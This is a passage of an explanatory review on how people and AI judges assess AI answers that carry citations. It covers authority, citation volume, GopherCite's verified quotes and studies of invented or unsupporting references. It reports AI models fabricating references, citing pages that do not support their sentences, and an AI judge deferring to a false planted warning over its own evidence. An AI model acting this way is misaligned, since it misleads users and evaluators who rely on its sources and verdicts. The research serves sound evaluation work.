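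It also breaks down if too few raters look. With the same gain and loss, a sender would still benefit from a bad link if raters opened only 2% of links. Every false claim could then carry a link, and the likelihood ratio would be 1. Readers also have less reason to check a claim when they are already confident in it. *Public Persuasion with Endogenous Fact-Checking* (Lukyanov and Safaryan, 2025) models a reader who gives a claim probability μ and gains μ(1 − μ) from verifying it. The gain is 0.24 for a reader who is 60% confident but only 0.09 for one who is 90% confident, so a persuasive signal can discourage the check that would expose a false claim.

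Even expert readers miss bad references. Ansari (2026), in *Compound Deception in Elite Peer Review*, analysed 100 fabricated citations in 53 papers that NeurIPS, a leading AI conference, had accepted after three to five experts reviewed each one. *LLM hallucinations in the wild* (2026) reports that most references to non-existent work also get past the moderators of a preprint site. Still, a bad reference has more chances of being exposed in a public document than in a private chat, where an answer usually has one reader. If 100 people read the document and each has a 1% chance of opening a given link, there is a 63% chance that at least one of them will.

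The threat of exposure can deter a sender from including a bad link only if the sender can tell that the link is bad. *Detecting and Correcting Reference Hallucinations in Commercial LLMs and Deep Research Agents* (2026) cites a 2023 study of GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 that found links in 18% of fabricated citations but only 5% of real ones. The likelihood ratio was about 0.28, so a link should have lowered a reader's confidence that the cited work existed. Those models are old, and a model that copies its links from a live search should do much better.

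Finally, if raters check only that a linked page exists, the threat of a check deters senders from inventing pages but not from citing real pages that don't support the claim. Senders may also avoid checks by making less specific claims. Lukyanov and Safaryan argue that easier fact-checking can lead a sender with a large audience to make its public message less informative, although they note that models with a single reader can give the opposite result.

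### Track records

Spence's job seekers appear on the market too rarely to build a reputation for honesty, so employers rely on education, which is a credible signal because of its cost. An AI model answers similar questions millions of times, so people can check some of its answers and use the results to judge how much to trust the rest.

Goldman considers an expert's track record perhaps the best evidence a novice can have. Novices can sometimes check an expert's answer later even if they couldn't have worked it out themselves. Few people can work out whether there will be an eclipse over Santa Fe on a given day in 2130, but anyone there on that day can see whether the astronomer was right. Similarly, a car owner who couldn't have diagnosed a fault can tell that the mechanic's repair worked. Correct answers are unlikely to be lucky guesses when there were thousands of possibilities.

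Someone who defers to a source with a good record will sometimes accept a wrong answer. Fok and Weld distinguish two ways to judge such reliance: by outcome, it is appropriate only if the person accepts right answers and rejects wrong ones, while by strategy, it is appropriate if the person defers when the model is more likely than they are to be right. In their example, a person who is right 60% of the time gets advice from a model that is right 99.999% of the time. If the person defers and the model is wrong, the outcome is bad but the strategy was sound. However, someone who always defers can never do better than the model alone.

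A record also has to be long enough. A model that is right only 86% of the time would still get twenty out of twenty answers right about once in 20 attempts. Ruling out an error rate above 1% with the same confidence would take about 300 right answers in a row. As with the test numbers for a prime, someone other than the sender should choose which answers count.

The earlier questions must also resemble the present one. A model's record in arithmetic is weak evidence of its reliability on drug trials, and its record on famous trials may be weak evidence of its reliability on obscure ones. Goldman suggests that a novice can extend some trust from proven experts to the people they train. A rater might extend some trust from one version of an AI model to the next, but the new version may make different mistakes that nobody has had time to find.

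## How authority, volume, specificity and fluency raise confidence

When raters have no track record to go on, four features of an answer can make them more confident in it before they check anything: authority (an expert, institution or reference supports the claim), volume (a lot of support), specificity (precise or detailed claims) and fluency (text that reads easily and sounds sure). Each can also help raters check the claim.

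### Authority

A bracketed citation number is about the smallest appeal to authority a model can make. It implies that someone else has written the same thing and that the reader could look it up. In *Citations and Trust in LLM Generated Answers*, Ding, Facciani and colleagues (2025) measured how much citations increase trust. They recruited 303 people online, who each asked ChatGPT ten questions of their own and received answers of at most three sentences. Depending on the participant's group, the answers had zero, one or five citations. Participants rated their trust in each answer from 1 to 10.

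Some participants received valid citations, meaning they led to the top Google results for the answer's text. Others received random web addresses left over from other people's questions. Both kinds appeared as bare numbers, and participants saw the address only if they hovered over the number.

Average trust was 7.73 without citations, 8.10 with one and 8.17 with five. One citation produced nearly all of the gain, and the difference between one and five was not statistically significant.

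Ding and colleagues' figures don't establish their conclusion that even random citations raised trust. In their regression, having any citation added 0.39 points and having a random one subtracted 0.27, so answers with random citations scored only about 0.13 points higher than answers with none. They report no direct test of this difference. Judging by the spread of the ratings, its standard error is about 0.11 even if each person's ten ratings are treated as independent, so the difference could easily be due to chance.

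Participants looked at an address for only 193 of the 1,976 answers that had citations. For the other 90%, they couldn't have known whether a citation was valid or random, so any trust it added came from its presence alone.

This also makes the 0.27-point penalty for random citations hard to explain. When people looked at the random citations in an answer, they gave it an average rating of 7.55, about 0.6 below the average for all answers with citations. If they looked at the citations in a tenth of the answers with random citations, that would lower the group's average by only about 0.06. Most of the penalty may be a chance difference between the groups.

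People gave lower ratings to answers whose citations they looked at. This is a correlation, since participants chose when to look. Seeing an irrelevant address may have lowered their trust, but Ding and colleagues favour the explanation that people were more likely to look when they already doubted an answer. After people looked at a citation, even a random one, their ratings of later answers did not change significantly. The study also counted hovering over a citation number as "checking", although this reveals only the page's address and not what the page says.

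Authority helps a rater check a claim when it comes with a name to search for. Searching for the neurologist who led the drug D trial, for instance, would probably bring up the report within a minute, and would work just as well if the neurologist were obscure. Sometimes the claim is about the authority itself. If the claim is that an association of neurologists recommends drug D, the rater can find out from the association's guideline whether it does, but not whether the drug works.

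### Volume

Votes from a public website suggest that the number of citations matters more than Ding and colleagues found. On Search Arena, a visitor asks a question, two anonymous AI models search the web and answer it, and the visitor votes for the better answer. Miroyan, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Search Arena*, analysed more than 12,000 of these votes with a Bradley–Terry model, a standard method for paired contests. It gives each AI model a strength and adds a term for each feature of the answers:

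log-odds that A beats B = strength of A − strength of B + coefficient × (feature of A − feature of B)

A positive coefficient means that voters tended to choose the answer with more of the feature. The differences are normalised so that the coefficients for different features are comparable. The coefficient for the number of citations was 0.209, which means that if two models are equally strong, an answer one unit ahead on citations has about a 55% chance of winning.

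Miroyan and colleagues also had an AI model split the answers from about 800 conversations into claims and compare each claim with the page it cited. The coefficient was 0.29 for citations that supported their claim and 0.27 for irrelevant ones. Either would raise an answer's chance of winning from 50% to about 57%. The number of citations that contradicted their claim had no clear effect.

These voters may have liked irrelevant citations because they didn't notice that they were irrelevant. When Miroyan and colleagues inspected the irrelevant cases, they found pages that were loosely related to the claim, and claims that went slightly beyond what the page said. Someone would have to read the page to notice either problem, so the votes fit the simpler explanation that most people didn't read the pages.

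Answers that cited technical sites, community blogs or social media did slightly better with visitors than expected, and answers that cited Wikipedia did slightly worse, so visitors weren't simply rewarding prestigious sources. Miroyan and colleagues suggest that Wikipedia articles are often too broad for the question or too old for a question about current events.

#### Researchers voted differently

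*SciArena* (Zhao, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) ran a similar contest for scientific questions. Most of its data came from 102 researchers, largely graduate students, who had each published at least two peer-reviewed papers and taken an hour of training. The paper compares its results with those from Search Arena.

| Feature of the answer | Search Arena coefficient | SciArena coefficient |
|---|---|---|
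| Number of citations | 0.209 | 0.039 |
| Citations that support the claim | 0.29 | 0.155 |
| Irrelevant citations | 0.27 | −0.154 (including contradicting ones) |
| Length | 0.334 | 0.141 |

The researchers penalised bad citations about as strongly as they rewarded good ones, and the sheer number of citations made little difference to them.

Hou, Daumé and colleagues (2026), in *On the Role of Citations in Preference Data*, reanalysed 12,249 of the SciArena votes. They separated the number of citations from their diversity, and controlled for the length of each answer and for how much of its content was missing from the other answer. Their measure of diversity is

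diversity = −Σ pᵢ log₂ pᵢ

where pᵢ is the share of the citations that go to source i. Twelve citations that divide evenly among four papers have a diversity of 2. If nine of them go to one paper and the other three papers get one each, it falls to about 1.2. Four citations, one for each paper, again score 2.

A one-standard-deviation advantage in diversity raised an answer's chance of winning by 1.8 percentage points, while the same advantage in the number of citations lowered it by 3.5. The drop is estimated for answers of equal diversity, so it mostly reflects repeated citations of the same papers, not a preference for fewer papers. An answer that cites four papers once each would do better than one that cites the same four three times each. Zhao and colleagues, whose model had no separate term for diversity, found a slightly positive coefficient for the number of citations in data from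 the same platform.

The diversity effect is small and only just statistically significant, but Hou and colleagues found the same pattern in a second dataset, ResearchQA, with 169 comparisons by PhD-level annotators. Diversity added 11.7 points and the number of citations subtracted 6.5. Length added 21.4 points, so experts can favour long answers too, perhaps because the longer answers there covered more.

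#### Why the two groups differed

Researchers may be better at spotting a bad citation because someone who knows a field can often tell from a paper's title and authors that it has nothing to do with the claim, while a member of the public would have to open the paper.

Access to the sources probably explains less. The researchers could consult the cited papers, but visitors to Search Arena could presumably follow links too, and neither study reports how often voters consulted the sources.

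SciArena also gave both models the same 30 passages from scientific papers, so an answer with more citations did not come from a better search. On Search Arena, each model ran its own search, so extra citations may reflect a more thorough one. The analysis adjusts for differences in the models' overall strength, but the same model may still search more successfully for one question than for another.

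Length could have affected the Search Arena result too. Voters there preferred longer answers, which have room for more citations of every kind, and Miroyan and colleagues mention no control for length when they compare supporting and irrelevant citations. Length could therefore have raised both coefficients, but it is unlikely to be the whole explanation, because Zhao and colleagues mention no such control either and still found a negative coefficient for bad citations.

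Differences in both the raters and the answers seem the most likely explanation, but a firm conclusion would require both groups to judge the same answers. Ding and colleagues assigned the number of citations at random and found that answers with five citations scored only 0.07 points higher on trust than answers with one. This is a reason to suspect that some of the association in Search Arena comes from better or longer answers.

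An older experiment suggests that volume matters most when readers have little at stake. Petty and Cacioppo (1984), in *The Effects of Involvement on Responses to Argument Quantity and Quality*, gave students three or nine arguments for a new university exam. Some students believed they might have to take the exam, and others believed it was years away. Nine arguments persuaded the second group more than three did, even when the arguments were weak. Extra weak arguments did not make the first group more persuaded. Hurried raters may resemble the second group, since an answer rarely affects them personally.

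Volume helps with checking when it gives the rater more ways to reach the evidence. If the only report on drug D is behind a paywall, a second citation to a free copy lets the rater check the figures. More citations may also prompt more people to look at them. In Ding and colleagues' experiment, 59 of the 101 people shown five citations looked at one or more, compared with 24 of the 96 shown a single citation. Some of that gap may be accidental, because a mouse is more likely to pass over one of five citation numbers than over a single one.

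### Specificity

Adding detail to a claim can make it seem more likely, even though it can only make it less likely. Tversky and Kahneman (1983), in *Extensional Versus Intuitive Reasoning*, described a woman called Linda who had studied philosophy and cared deeply about social justice. They asked students whether Linda was more likely to be a bank teller or a bank teller who was active in the feminist movement. About 85% chose the second, although every feminist bank teller is a bank teller. The detail made the description fit Linda better, and the students apparently judged the fit instead of the probability.

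Some participants may have read "bank teller" as "bank teller who is not a feminist", which would make their choice reasonable. But when Tversky and Kahneman stated that the "bank teller" option applied whether or not Linda was a feminist, 57% still made the error.

Suppose a model claims that a trial found drug D cut migraine days from 8 to 5, and a rater gives this claim a 0.6 probability of being right. The model then adds that the trial lasted 24 weeks, enrolled 412 adults and took place in Denmark. Even if each detail has a 0.8 probability of being right given everything before it, the whole statement has a probability of only 0.6 × 0.8³, or about 0.31. Many readers would still find the longer version more convincing.

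They are sometimes right to do so. In the Linda problem nobody vouches for either option, whereas a sender chose to tell the rater about Denmark and the 412 adults. If the sender would know these details only from reading the report, they are evidence that the report exists. People also take a precise estimate as a sign that the person giving it is confident, as Jerez-Fernandez, Angulo and Oppenheimer (2014) found in *Show Me the Numbers*. This inference fails for a model that is equally precise about everything.

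Detail can also make a false claim easier to catch. Nobody can refute the statement that "many patients improve considerably" on drug D, because almost any result would fit it. The longer statement could be wrong in several ways, and a rater can check it against public registers, which list the length, size and location of many trials. If three invented details each had an independent one in ten chance of matching a real trial of drug D, all three would match once in a thousand attempts. A match on all three would then be very strong evidence that the trial took place.

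That test would not catch a sender who took a real trial and changed only the result. The length, size and country would all match, and a rater who confirmed them might feel that the claim had passed three checks, although none of them tested the fall in migraine days. Like padding, true details around a false figure use up the rater's time. The most useful details, such as the dose and week the disputed figure applies to, lead the rater to the right row of the results.

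Ando and Harada (2026), in *Aligning Large Language Model Behavior with Human Citation Preferences*, provide indirect evidence that numbers make readers want a citation. They showed 402 people pairs of sentences from Wikipedia and asked which should have a citation. People chose sentences containing numbers 61.9% of the time. They preferred sentences flagged as medical claims to those in each of the seven other categories, in one case 75.9% of the time. Personal names made little difference, as people chose sentences containing them 51.7% of the time.

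Readers may want a citation without opening it. If they feel that a figure needs a source, and a bracketed number satisfies most of them, a precise figure with an unopened link may persuade them more than either would alone. None of these experiments tested the combination.

### Fluency and length

People tend to believe information that is easy to take in. In *Effects of Perceptual Fluency on Judgments of Truth* (1999), Reber and Schwarz showed people short statements such as "Osorno is in Chile" in colours that were easy or hard to read against the background. People judged the easy-to-read statements true somewhat more often. The colours were unrelated to what the statements said, so the experiment separates ease of reading from content. The usual explanation is that familiar things are easy to process, and people mistake the ease for familiarity.

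AI answers vary more in length and tone than in legibility. Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2024) tested the effects of length and tone in *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know*. They had AI models write nine versions of each explanation, combining three lengths with three levels of stated confidence ("I am not sure", "I am somewhat sure" and "I am sure"). Long explanations typically had 64 to 115 words, depending on the model, and short ones had 24 to 34. The shortest versions gave only the answer and the stated confidence, in about nine words. Each of 179 people saw one version of each of 40 answers and estimated the probability that the answer was right.

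People were more confident in an answer with a short explanation than in one with none, and more confident still when the explanation was long. Steyvers and colleagues also measured how well people could tell right answers from wrong ones, by calculating the probability that a person rates a randomly chosen right answer above a randomly chosen wrong one. People scored 0.54 with long explanations and 0.57 with none, where guessing would score 0.5. The difference is too small to show that explanations did harm, but the data give moderate evidence that length didn't affect how well people told right answers from wrong ones.

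Most participants could not check the model's answers. They were not experts, and they were told not to look anything up for the trivia questions. On the multiple-choice questions, they also chose their own answers, and those who disagreed with the model were right only 33% of the time. The experiment therefore shows how length affects raters who can't check, and a physicist reading about physics might do better. The models, such as GPT-3.5, are also old.

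Length differs from fluency, since a long explanation takes more effort to read and usually contains more reasons. Steyvers and colleagues connect their result with research on how length persuades, including Oppenheimer (2006). That paper is better evidence about ease of reading, because it found that readers thought less of writers who used needlessly long words. Readers may therefore be most confident in a model's explanation when it is long but simple.

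Stated confidence also strongly affected people's ratings, which were highest for "I am sure", lower for "I am somewhat sure" and lowest for "I am not sure". This signal can be informative. The models' internal probabilities, which users don't normally see, scored between 0.75 and 0.78 at separating right answers from wrong ones, while people reading the ordinary explanations scored about 0.6. When Steyvers and colleagues looked only at cases where the stated confidence happened to match the internal probability, people were better at telling right answers from wrong ones. Wording can convey only the information the model has, which may be why Zhu and colleagues gained little from a similar change.

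A short explanation can make an answer checkable. In one of Steyvers and colleagues' questions, a moving cart hits a stationary one and sticks to it, and the person has to say what the two carts have in common immediately afterwards. The answer is their velocity, because carts that are stuck together must move together, and most readers can confirm this at once. In one of the confident short explanations, the reason was instead that velocity "is conserved in collisions". That is false (momentum is conserved), but it sounds like physics and leads to the right answer.

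Fluent writing also makes a real argument easier to check, because a rater who doesn't have to untangle the sentences can spend that time on the steps. Polishing helps if it keeps every step, but it can also hide a gap in the argument, which does harm.

### Which signals move AI raters

Hou and colleagues had four open AI models judge the same SciArena answers as the researchers, but without access to the cited papers. Only Skywork-Critic had been trained specifically to judge answers. The table gives the change in an answer's chance of winning, in percentage points, for a one-standard-deviation advantage in each feature.

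| Judge | Diversity of citations | Number of citations | Length | Content missing from the other answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Researchers | +1.8 | −3.5 | no clear effect | +4.2 |
| Llama 3.3 | +7.5 | −2.1 | +10.1 | +11.3 |
| Gemma 3 | +5.2 | no clear effect | +11.1 | +13.5 |
| Qwen3 | +6.2 | no clear effect | +9.4 | +18.0 |
| Skywork-Critic | +7.0 | −12.8 | no clear effect | +9.2 |

All four AI judges favoured diverse citations more strongly than the researchers did, although the judges couldn't open any of them. Three also favoured longer answers. When Hou and colleagues told the judges not to let length influence them, at least 97% of each judge's decisions stayed the same. The findings on citations and length are correlations, and a judge may favour a longer answer partly because it is more complete, although the analysis controlled for one measure of content.

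Hou and colleagues tested the effect of citations more directly by altering the reference lists of answers in ResearchQA and leaving the rest of the text alone. Replacing the publication years with wrong ones, or shuffling the words in the titles, lowered all four judges' preference for an answer by 5.9 to 20.1 percentage points. The judges therefore respond to visible defects, but not always in proportion to how serious they are. Wrong years in the past lowered preference more than years in the future, which are obviously impossible. Swapping the web addresses, so that each title led to the wrong page, lowered it by only 2 to 4 points, and the effect was significant for only two judges. Swapped addresses would probably be the worst of these faults for a person who wanted to check a source.

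The AI judges also missed mismatches between citations and reference lists, which they could have found without opening any sources. Some ResearchQA answers had citation numbers with no matching entry in the reference list, or entries that the text never cited. A one-standard-deviation increase in these mismatches lowered an answer's chance of winning among the human annotators by 10.1 points, but had no significant effect on any of the AI judges.

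AI raters respond to authority as well. *The Silent Judge* (2025) had AI judges compare two answers labelled with their supposed source, then compare the same answers with the labels swapped. GPT-4o most favoured answers labelled "expert", followed by those labelled as coming from a human, an AI model and an unknown source. On a set of creative-writing comparisons, swapping the "human" and "AI" labels shifted GPT-4o's verdicts by 16% and Gemini's by 22%. Because the answers stayed the same, this is a cleaner test of authority than votes on real citations.

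*Faithful or Fabricated?* (2026) summarises earlier work by Wu and Aji, who found that AI judges preferred eloquent answers to more accurate ones and justified the choice by praising the style. There is less evidence on specificity. In Ando and Harada's study, all eleven AI models chose sentences with numbers for a citation less often than people did, though GPT-5 and Claude came within a percentage point. This suggests that some models are less likely than people to ask for a figure to be supported, but not that they are more likely to believe it.

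Most of these judges saw only text, and Hou and colleagues recommend giving them access to the cited documents. That should help with claims that can be checked against those documents, but it may not be enough. *Grounded but Not Immune* (2026) tested AI judges that could gather their own evidence. In its main example, another AI system had moved 200 rows of data to a new database, and two judges confirmed that all 200 had arrived. One judge had also received a false warning, supposedly from an expert, that the work had failed. Despite its own check, that judge deferred to the warning and failed the work with a score of 0.70, while the other judge gave it 0.99.

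## From a verified quote to a verified claim

A rater who finds the quoted sentence on page 6 of the report on drug D knows that the quote is genuine. But the user asked whether drug D helps, so what matters in the end is the broader claim that it cuts migraine days from about 8 to 5 a month. The quote establishes this claim only if five things are true:

1. The source exists and contains the quoted words.
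2. The text around the quote does not change its meaning.
3. The quote entails the model's sentence about the trial, meaning that the sentence must be true if the quote is.
4. The source is right.
5. The claim still holds given the evidence that the model did not show.

The claim that drug D "cut" migraine days by three may be unsupported for several reasons. The model may have made up the quote. If the quote is real, the line above it may limit it to patients who took every dose, and they may have done better than the rest. If it covers all patients, it still doesn't show that the drug caused the reduction, because patients on placebo may have improved too. Even if the placebo group didn't improve, the investigators may have miscounted the days or lost some of the diaries. And if they made no mistakes, two larger trials that the model left out may have found no benefit.

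The table gives a rough estimate of the effort each check takes and an invented probability that the step holds, given that all the steps above it hold.

| Step | Cost of checking it for drug D | Can software do it? | Probability | All steps so far |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The source contains the words | Under a minute | Almost entirely | 0.99 | 0.99 |
| The context keeps the meaning | A few minutes of reading | Partly | 0.98 | 0.97 |
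| The quote entails the sentence | About a minute, once the rater knows the context | Mostly, with some errors | 0.95 | 0.92 |
| The source is right | Minutes to look for a retraction, years to repeat the trial | Only simple checks | 0.90 | 0.83 |
| The claim survives other evidence | Minutes for a quick search, months for a full review | Much of the searching, less of the weighing | 0.85 | 0.71 |

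The whole chain holds about 71% of the time, although the quote is almost certainly genuine. Confirming that page 6 contains the sentence is the quickest check, but it adds the least, raising the figure from 70.5% to 71.2%. Confirming the context and the entailment as well raises it to 76.5%. Ruling out contrary trials would alone raise it to about 83%, but a contractor can't do that in three minutes.

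When the link between a claim and its source breaks, the claim loses its support but may still be true. In July 2026 the journal PNAS retracted a commentary on the ageing brain. According to 李 and 梅 (2026), in *谁的锅？*, the commentary's authors had asked Microsoft Copilot to turn the catalogue numbers of their sources into formatted references. Most of the published references do not match any paper in public databases. If the catalogue numbers were correct, they pointed to real papers, which may well support what the commentary said.

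The 71% therefore measures how often the quote establishes the claim. The probability that the claim is true is higher. If half of the claims with a broken chain were true anyway, about 85% of all claims would be true. Unlike a missing source, contrary evidence such as two large trials that found no benefit would count against drug D.

### GopherCite

Forcing a model to quote its sources word for word began with GopherCite, a 280-billion-parameter model from DeepMind. Menick, Trebacz and colleagues (2022) describe it in *Teaching language models to support answers with verified quotes*. GopherCite passes the user's question to Google Search and reads long extracts from the results. It then writes a short answer, a document's title and a quote from that document. While it writes the quote, the software permits only words that continue an exact passage from the document, so the model cannot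 make up a quote.

Contractors rated the answers, and Menick and colleagues trained the model on their ratings. The contractors judged two things:

- An answer was *plausible* if it was a reasonable, on-topic reply, as it might occur in a conversation.
- It was *supported* if the quote was enough to convince the rater that the whole answer was true. An answer that needed further information, or that the rater happened to know was false, did not count as supported.

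An answer can be supported or plausible without being both. When asked why strawberries have their seeds on the outside, GopherCite answered that they are the only fruit that does. That exact claim appeared on a web page, so raters marked the answer as supported, but not plausible. When asked when the pubs ran dry in a poem, GopherCite gave an exact date that was not in the verse it quoted, and raters found that answer plausible but unsupported.

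The best versions of GopherCite gave plausible and supported answers to 80% of 115 factual questions that people had typed into Google, and to 67% of 121 questions from a Reddit forum where people ask for simple explanations. When the system declined the 30% of questions it was predicted to answer worst, the shares rose to more than 90% and 80% of the questions it answered.

Menick and colleagues also showed raters the correct answers to the Google questions, with quotes that they had picked from Wikipedia in different ways.

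| Quote shown with the correct answer | Plausible and supported |
|---|---|
| Random sentence from the right article | 3.5% |
| First sentence of the right article | 19.1% |
| Sentence most similar to the question and answer | 51.3% |
| Passage chosen by a person | 83.5% |

These figures are good evidence that the raters read the quotes. If a quote had worked only as a credibility signal, a random sentence from the right Wikipedia article would have done much better than 3.5%. The raters were also strict, rejecting about one in six correct answers even when a person had chosen the passage.

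But the raters saw only the quote and the document's title, and the reward model trained to predict their preferences received the same information. Neither could penalize an answer when the next paragraph of the document contradicted the quote. The ratings therefore tested whether the quote seemed to entail the answer, and the software guaranteed that the quote was real. Nobody systematically checked the context, the reliability of the source or the evidence left out.

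#### Supported answers that are false

GopherCite's results on TruthfulQA, a set of questions designed to draw out common misconceptions, show the gap between support and truth. Raters found 59.3% of its answers plausible and supported. When the same answers were rated with the help of a list of correct and incorrect answers, only 22.2% were judged both true and informative. Gopher, the model DeepMind built GopherCite from, scored 21.2% on the same measure without quoting anything. Only 22.4% of GopherCite's answers were true, whether or not they were informative, so at most 38% of its supported answers can have been true.

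Asked what drinking Red Bull gives you, GopherCite answered "wings" and quoted a page about the company's slogan. The quote was exact and the page was right about the slogan, but the slogan isn't evidence of what the drink does. GopherCite also answered another question by saying that firemen burn houses containing controversial books, and supported this with a quote about the novel *Fahrenheit 451*. The raters' comments suggest they knew these answers weren't literally true but marked them as supported anyway.

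Menick and colleagues see a deeper problem in the format itself. Requiring a quote for every answer favours claims that someone has written down. If no page states that Red Bull does not make people grow wings, the model has nothing to quote for that true answer. GopherCite did correctly answer that people use all of their brain, because someone had written an article debunking the myth that they use 10%.

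A literal, relevant quote can also come from a source that is wrong. GopherCite used whatever documents the search returned. Menick and colleagues doubted that a list of approved sources would solve this, since even Wikipedia contains errors and no list would cover every question. The problem remains in newer systems. Southern (2026) reports, in *AI Search Tools Cited A Made-Up Concept Within A Week, Paper Finds*, that researchers posted about an invented concept on websites that AI search tools tend to cite. Four tools cited it within a week, although most of the other topics they tried had little effect. A rater who checked quotes from those posts would have found that they matched the source exactly, even though the concept was made up.

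Finally, the model can cherry-pick quotes. A quote from one study looks convincing to a reader who doesn't know that several others failed to replicate its result. Menick and colleagues suggested that a second AI model could look for opposing quotes, and researchers later tested this idea in debates.

### Invented references

Most AI models lack the kind of constraint that DeepMind put on GopherCite, so the first thing to check is whether the cited source exists. *How LLMs Cite and Why It Matters* (Naser, 2026) tested ten models by asking them for academic references without a search tool. Depending on the model, between 11.4% and 56.8% of the references matched no paper in any of three large databases. Most of the models were small, cheap ones, such as GPT-5-mini and Claude Haiku 4.5.

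The check took a median of 1.2 seconds per reference. A web search found that 8 in a sample of 75 references the check had marked as invented were real. When at least three models gave the same reference, it existed 95.6% of the time, presumably because different models rarely invent the same title.

Models that search the web do better but still invent some links. *Detecting and Correcting Reference Hallucinations in Commercial LLMs and Deep Research Agents* tested the links from ten such systems from 2024 and 2025. If a page did not load, the study looked for an old copy in the Wayback Machine, a public archive of the web. An archived copy shows that the link once led to a real page, and a rater can often still read the copy. A dead link without one probably never worked. By this test, the systems invented between 3% and 13% of their links.

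The highest rate of invented links, 13.3%, came from Google's deep research agent, which is based on Gemini 2.5 Pro. A deep research agent runs many searches and then writes a long report. Google's gave an average of 113 links per report, of which about 15 were invented. The rate for OpenAI's agent was 3.5%.

This problem is easy to fix. The same researchers wrote an 83-line link checker and let three newer models use it while answering questions. The share of links the checker found broken fell from 5–16% to under 1%. The checker could not classify another 10 to 20% of links because of paywalls and blocks on automated visitors, though most of those pages probably exist. One small model, GPT-5-nano, ran the checker but kept proposing links the checker had already flagged.

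People who use AI to write scientific papers often skip even this check. *LLM hallucinations in the wild* measured the share of references in 2.5 million papers that matched no known title, and compared it with the share before chatbots spread. It estimates from the increase that authors added 146,932 invented references to four large collections in 2025. About 85% of the invented references in a set of biology preprints remained when a journal published the paper.

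Corrections are also rare afterwards. At the time of the Lancet study of fabricated references, 98.4% of the affected papers had been neither corrected nor retracted, according to *AI催生生物医学科研危机？* (林, 2026). Maxim Topaz, who led the study and discussed its results with 林, started it after an AI tool added an invented reference to a commentary Topaz was polishing. Topaz checked the citations but missed the invented one, which a journal editor then caught.

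A reference with no match may still point to a real source. *BibTeX Citation Hallucinations in Scientific Publishing Agents* (2026) distinguishes references to papers that do not exist from references that give the wrong author, year or title for a real paper. A rater with only three minutes may be unable to find a match for either kind. With a little more time, the rater can correct the second kind and then check the claim.

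### Whether the cited page supports the sentence

An audit from early 2023 provided two measures that researchers still use. Liu, Zhang and Liang, in *Evaluating Verifiability in Generative Search Engines*, defined *citation recall* as the share of an answer's statements that their citations fully support, and *citation precision* as the share of citations that support the statement they accompany. Suppose an answer about drug D contains four statements:

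- A trial found that drug D cut migraine days from 8 to 5. (One citation, which supports this.)
- Side effects were mild and the benefit lasted a year. (Two citations, each of which supports half.)
- Guidelines recommend drug D. (One citation, to a page about a different drug.)
- Doctors prescribe it widely. (No citation.)

Citations fully support two of the four statements, so recall is 50%. Three of the four citations help to support their statement, so precision is 75%. Two of those three each support only half of a statement, but they count because together they support all of it. An answer that cited every page on the web for every statement would have high recall but very low precision.

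This invented answer is about as good as the real ones from 2023. Liu and colleagues found an average recall of 51.5% and precision of 74.5% across four AI search engines, including Bing Chat and Perplexity. Answers that people rated more fluent and useful tended to have worse citations. Liu and colleagues suspect that some engines copied closely from their sources, which made the citations accurate but left the answers disjointed or off the point.

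Three studies from 2026 measured newer systems. Two of them examined AI Overviews, the AI-written summaries that Google puts above its search results:

- Xu, Iqbal and Montgomery (2026), in *Measuring Google AI Overviews*, collected summaries for trending searches in March and April and split them into 98,020 small claims.
- Agnoli, Barna and colleagues (2026), in *Does the Citation Matter?*, collected summaries for 3,611 health questions in September.
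- Onweller, Lumer and colleagues (2026), in *Cited but Not Verified*, had 14 models search the web and write research reports.

All three used AI models to compare the text with the cited pages.

| Study | Text | Compared with | Supported |
|---|---|---|---|
| Liu and colleagues | Sentences from AI search engines in 2023 | The sentence's own citations | 51.5% |
| Xu and colleagues | Small claims in Google's summaries | Any page cited in the summary | 89.0% |
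| Agnoli and colleagues | Cited statements in Google's summaries on health | The statement's own citations | 56.7% |
| Onweller and colleagues | Cited sentences in reports by 11 models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google | The sentence's own citations | 39–77% |

The two results for Google seem contradictory, especially because Xu and colleagues found 94.8% support on health topics. Part of the gap comes from the questions. Trending searches are short, while the health questions averaged 44 words and often described a patient's situation in detail. The studies also judged support differently. In the first, a small claim passed if any page cited in the summary supported it, and a typical summary cited eight pages. In the second, a statement passed only if a page that Google had attached to it supported the whole statement. The second test is closer to what a hurried rater would do, since few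 people would read all eight pages.

In one failure described by Agnoli and colleagues, a parent asked whether to call a doctor after a child bumped their head. The summary included advice to keep the child awake, which wasn't on any of the cited pages. The 56.7% figure leaves out factual statements with no citation, which made up about a fifth of the text. Counting those as unsupported, as Liu and colleagues did, would lower the figure to roughly 40%.

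In the study of research reports, at least 94% of links worked and at least 80% led to a page on the right topic for the 11 models from the three big companies. GPT-5.4's links all worked, and 93.7% led to a relevant page, but the page supported the facts in only 47.7% of cases. A rater who opens the link and skims the page will therefore pass many citations that don't support their sentence.

More searching made this worse. When Onweller and colleagues raised the limit on GPT-5.4's searches and other tool uses from 2 to 150, the share of supported citations fell from 79% to 17%. For Claude Opus 4.6, it fell from 80% to 58%. The researchers suspect models mix up facts when they have to combine many pages. The scoring may explain some of the drop, because it applied a citation at the end of a passage to every uncited sentence before it. A model that writes longer passages and means the citation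 only for the last sentence would lose points. Both models also have successors by now. Still, other results are similar. *DeepResearch Bench* (2025) found that Gemini 2.5 Pro's agent gave 111 effective citations per report, far more than its rivals, but that its citations were less accurate than those of Perplexity's agent. Users who prefer answers with many citations may be getting less reliable citations.

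These support rates cover the first three steps of the chain, whose combined probability was 0.92 in the example. If it is 56.7% instead, the whole chain holds only about 43% of the time, and if it is 89%, about 68% of the time.

#### How well software judges support

Checking whether a page supports a sentence takes a person minutes and an AI model seconds, so the model's error rate matters. Agnoli and colleagues used HallOumi, a small open model built for this job, and compared its judgments with people's on 100 statements. People judged 67 of them supported. HallOumi accepted 51 of those 67, and only 3 of the 33 that people judged unsupported. An acceptance therefore has a likelihood ratio of about 8.4, nearly as high as that of the good test described earlier. Most of HallOumi's mistakes were rejections of supported statements, so Agnoli and colleagues raised their estimate of the share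 of statements that are supported from HallOumi's raw 47.1% to 56.7%.

With only 100 statements, the true ratio could be quite different, and the estimate of 56.7% has a wide margin of error, from 45% to 69%. No one had written the summaries to fool HallOumi, either. Still, a rater could reasonably let such a tool sort the citations, then spend the three minutes on those it rejects.

Xu and colleagues found that the credibility of the cited websites was largely unrelated to whether the summaries represented them faithfully. A summary can misreport an excellent medical journal or accurately repeat a bad blog, so citing better sources would not make summaries more faithful to them.

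### Quoting from trusted text

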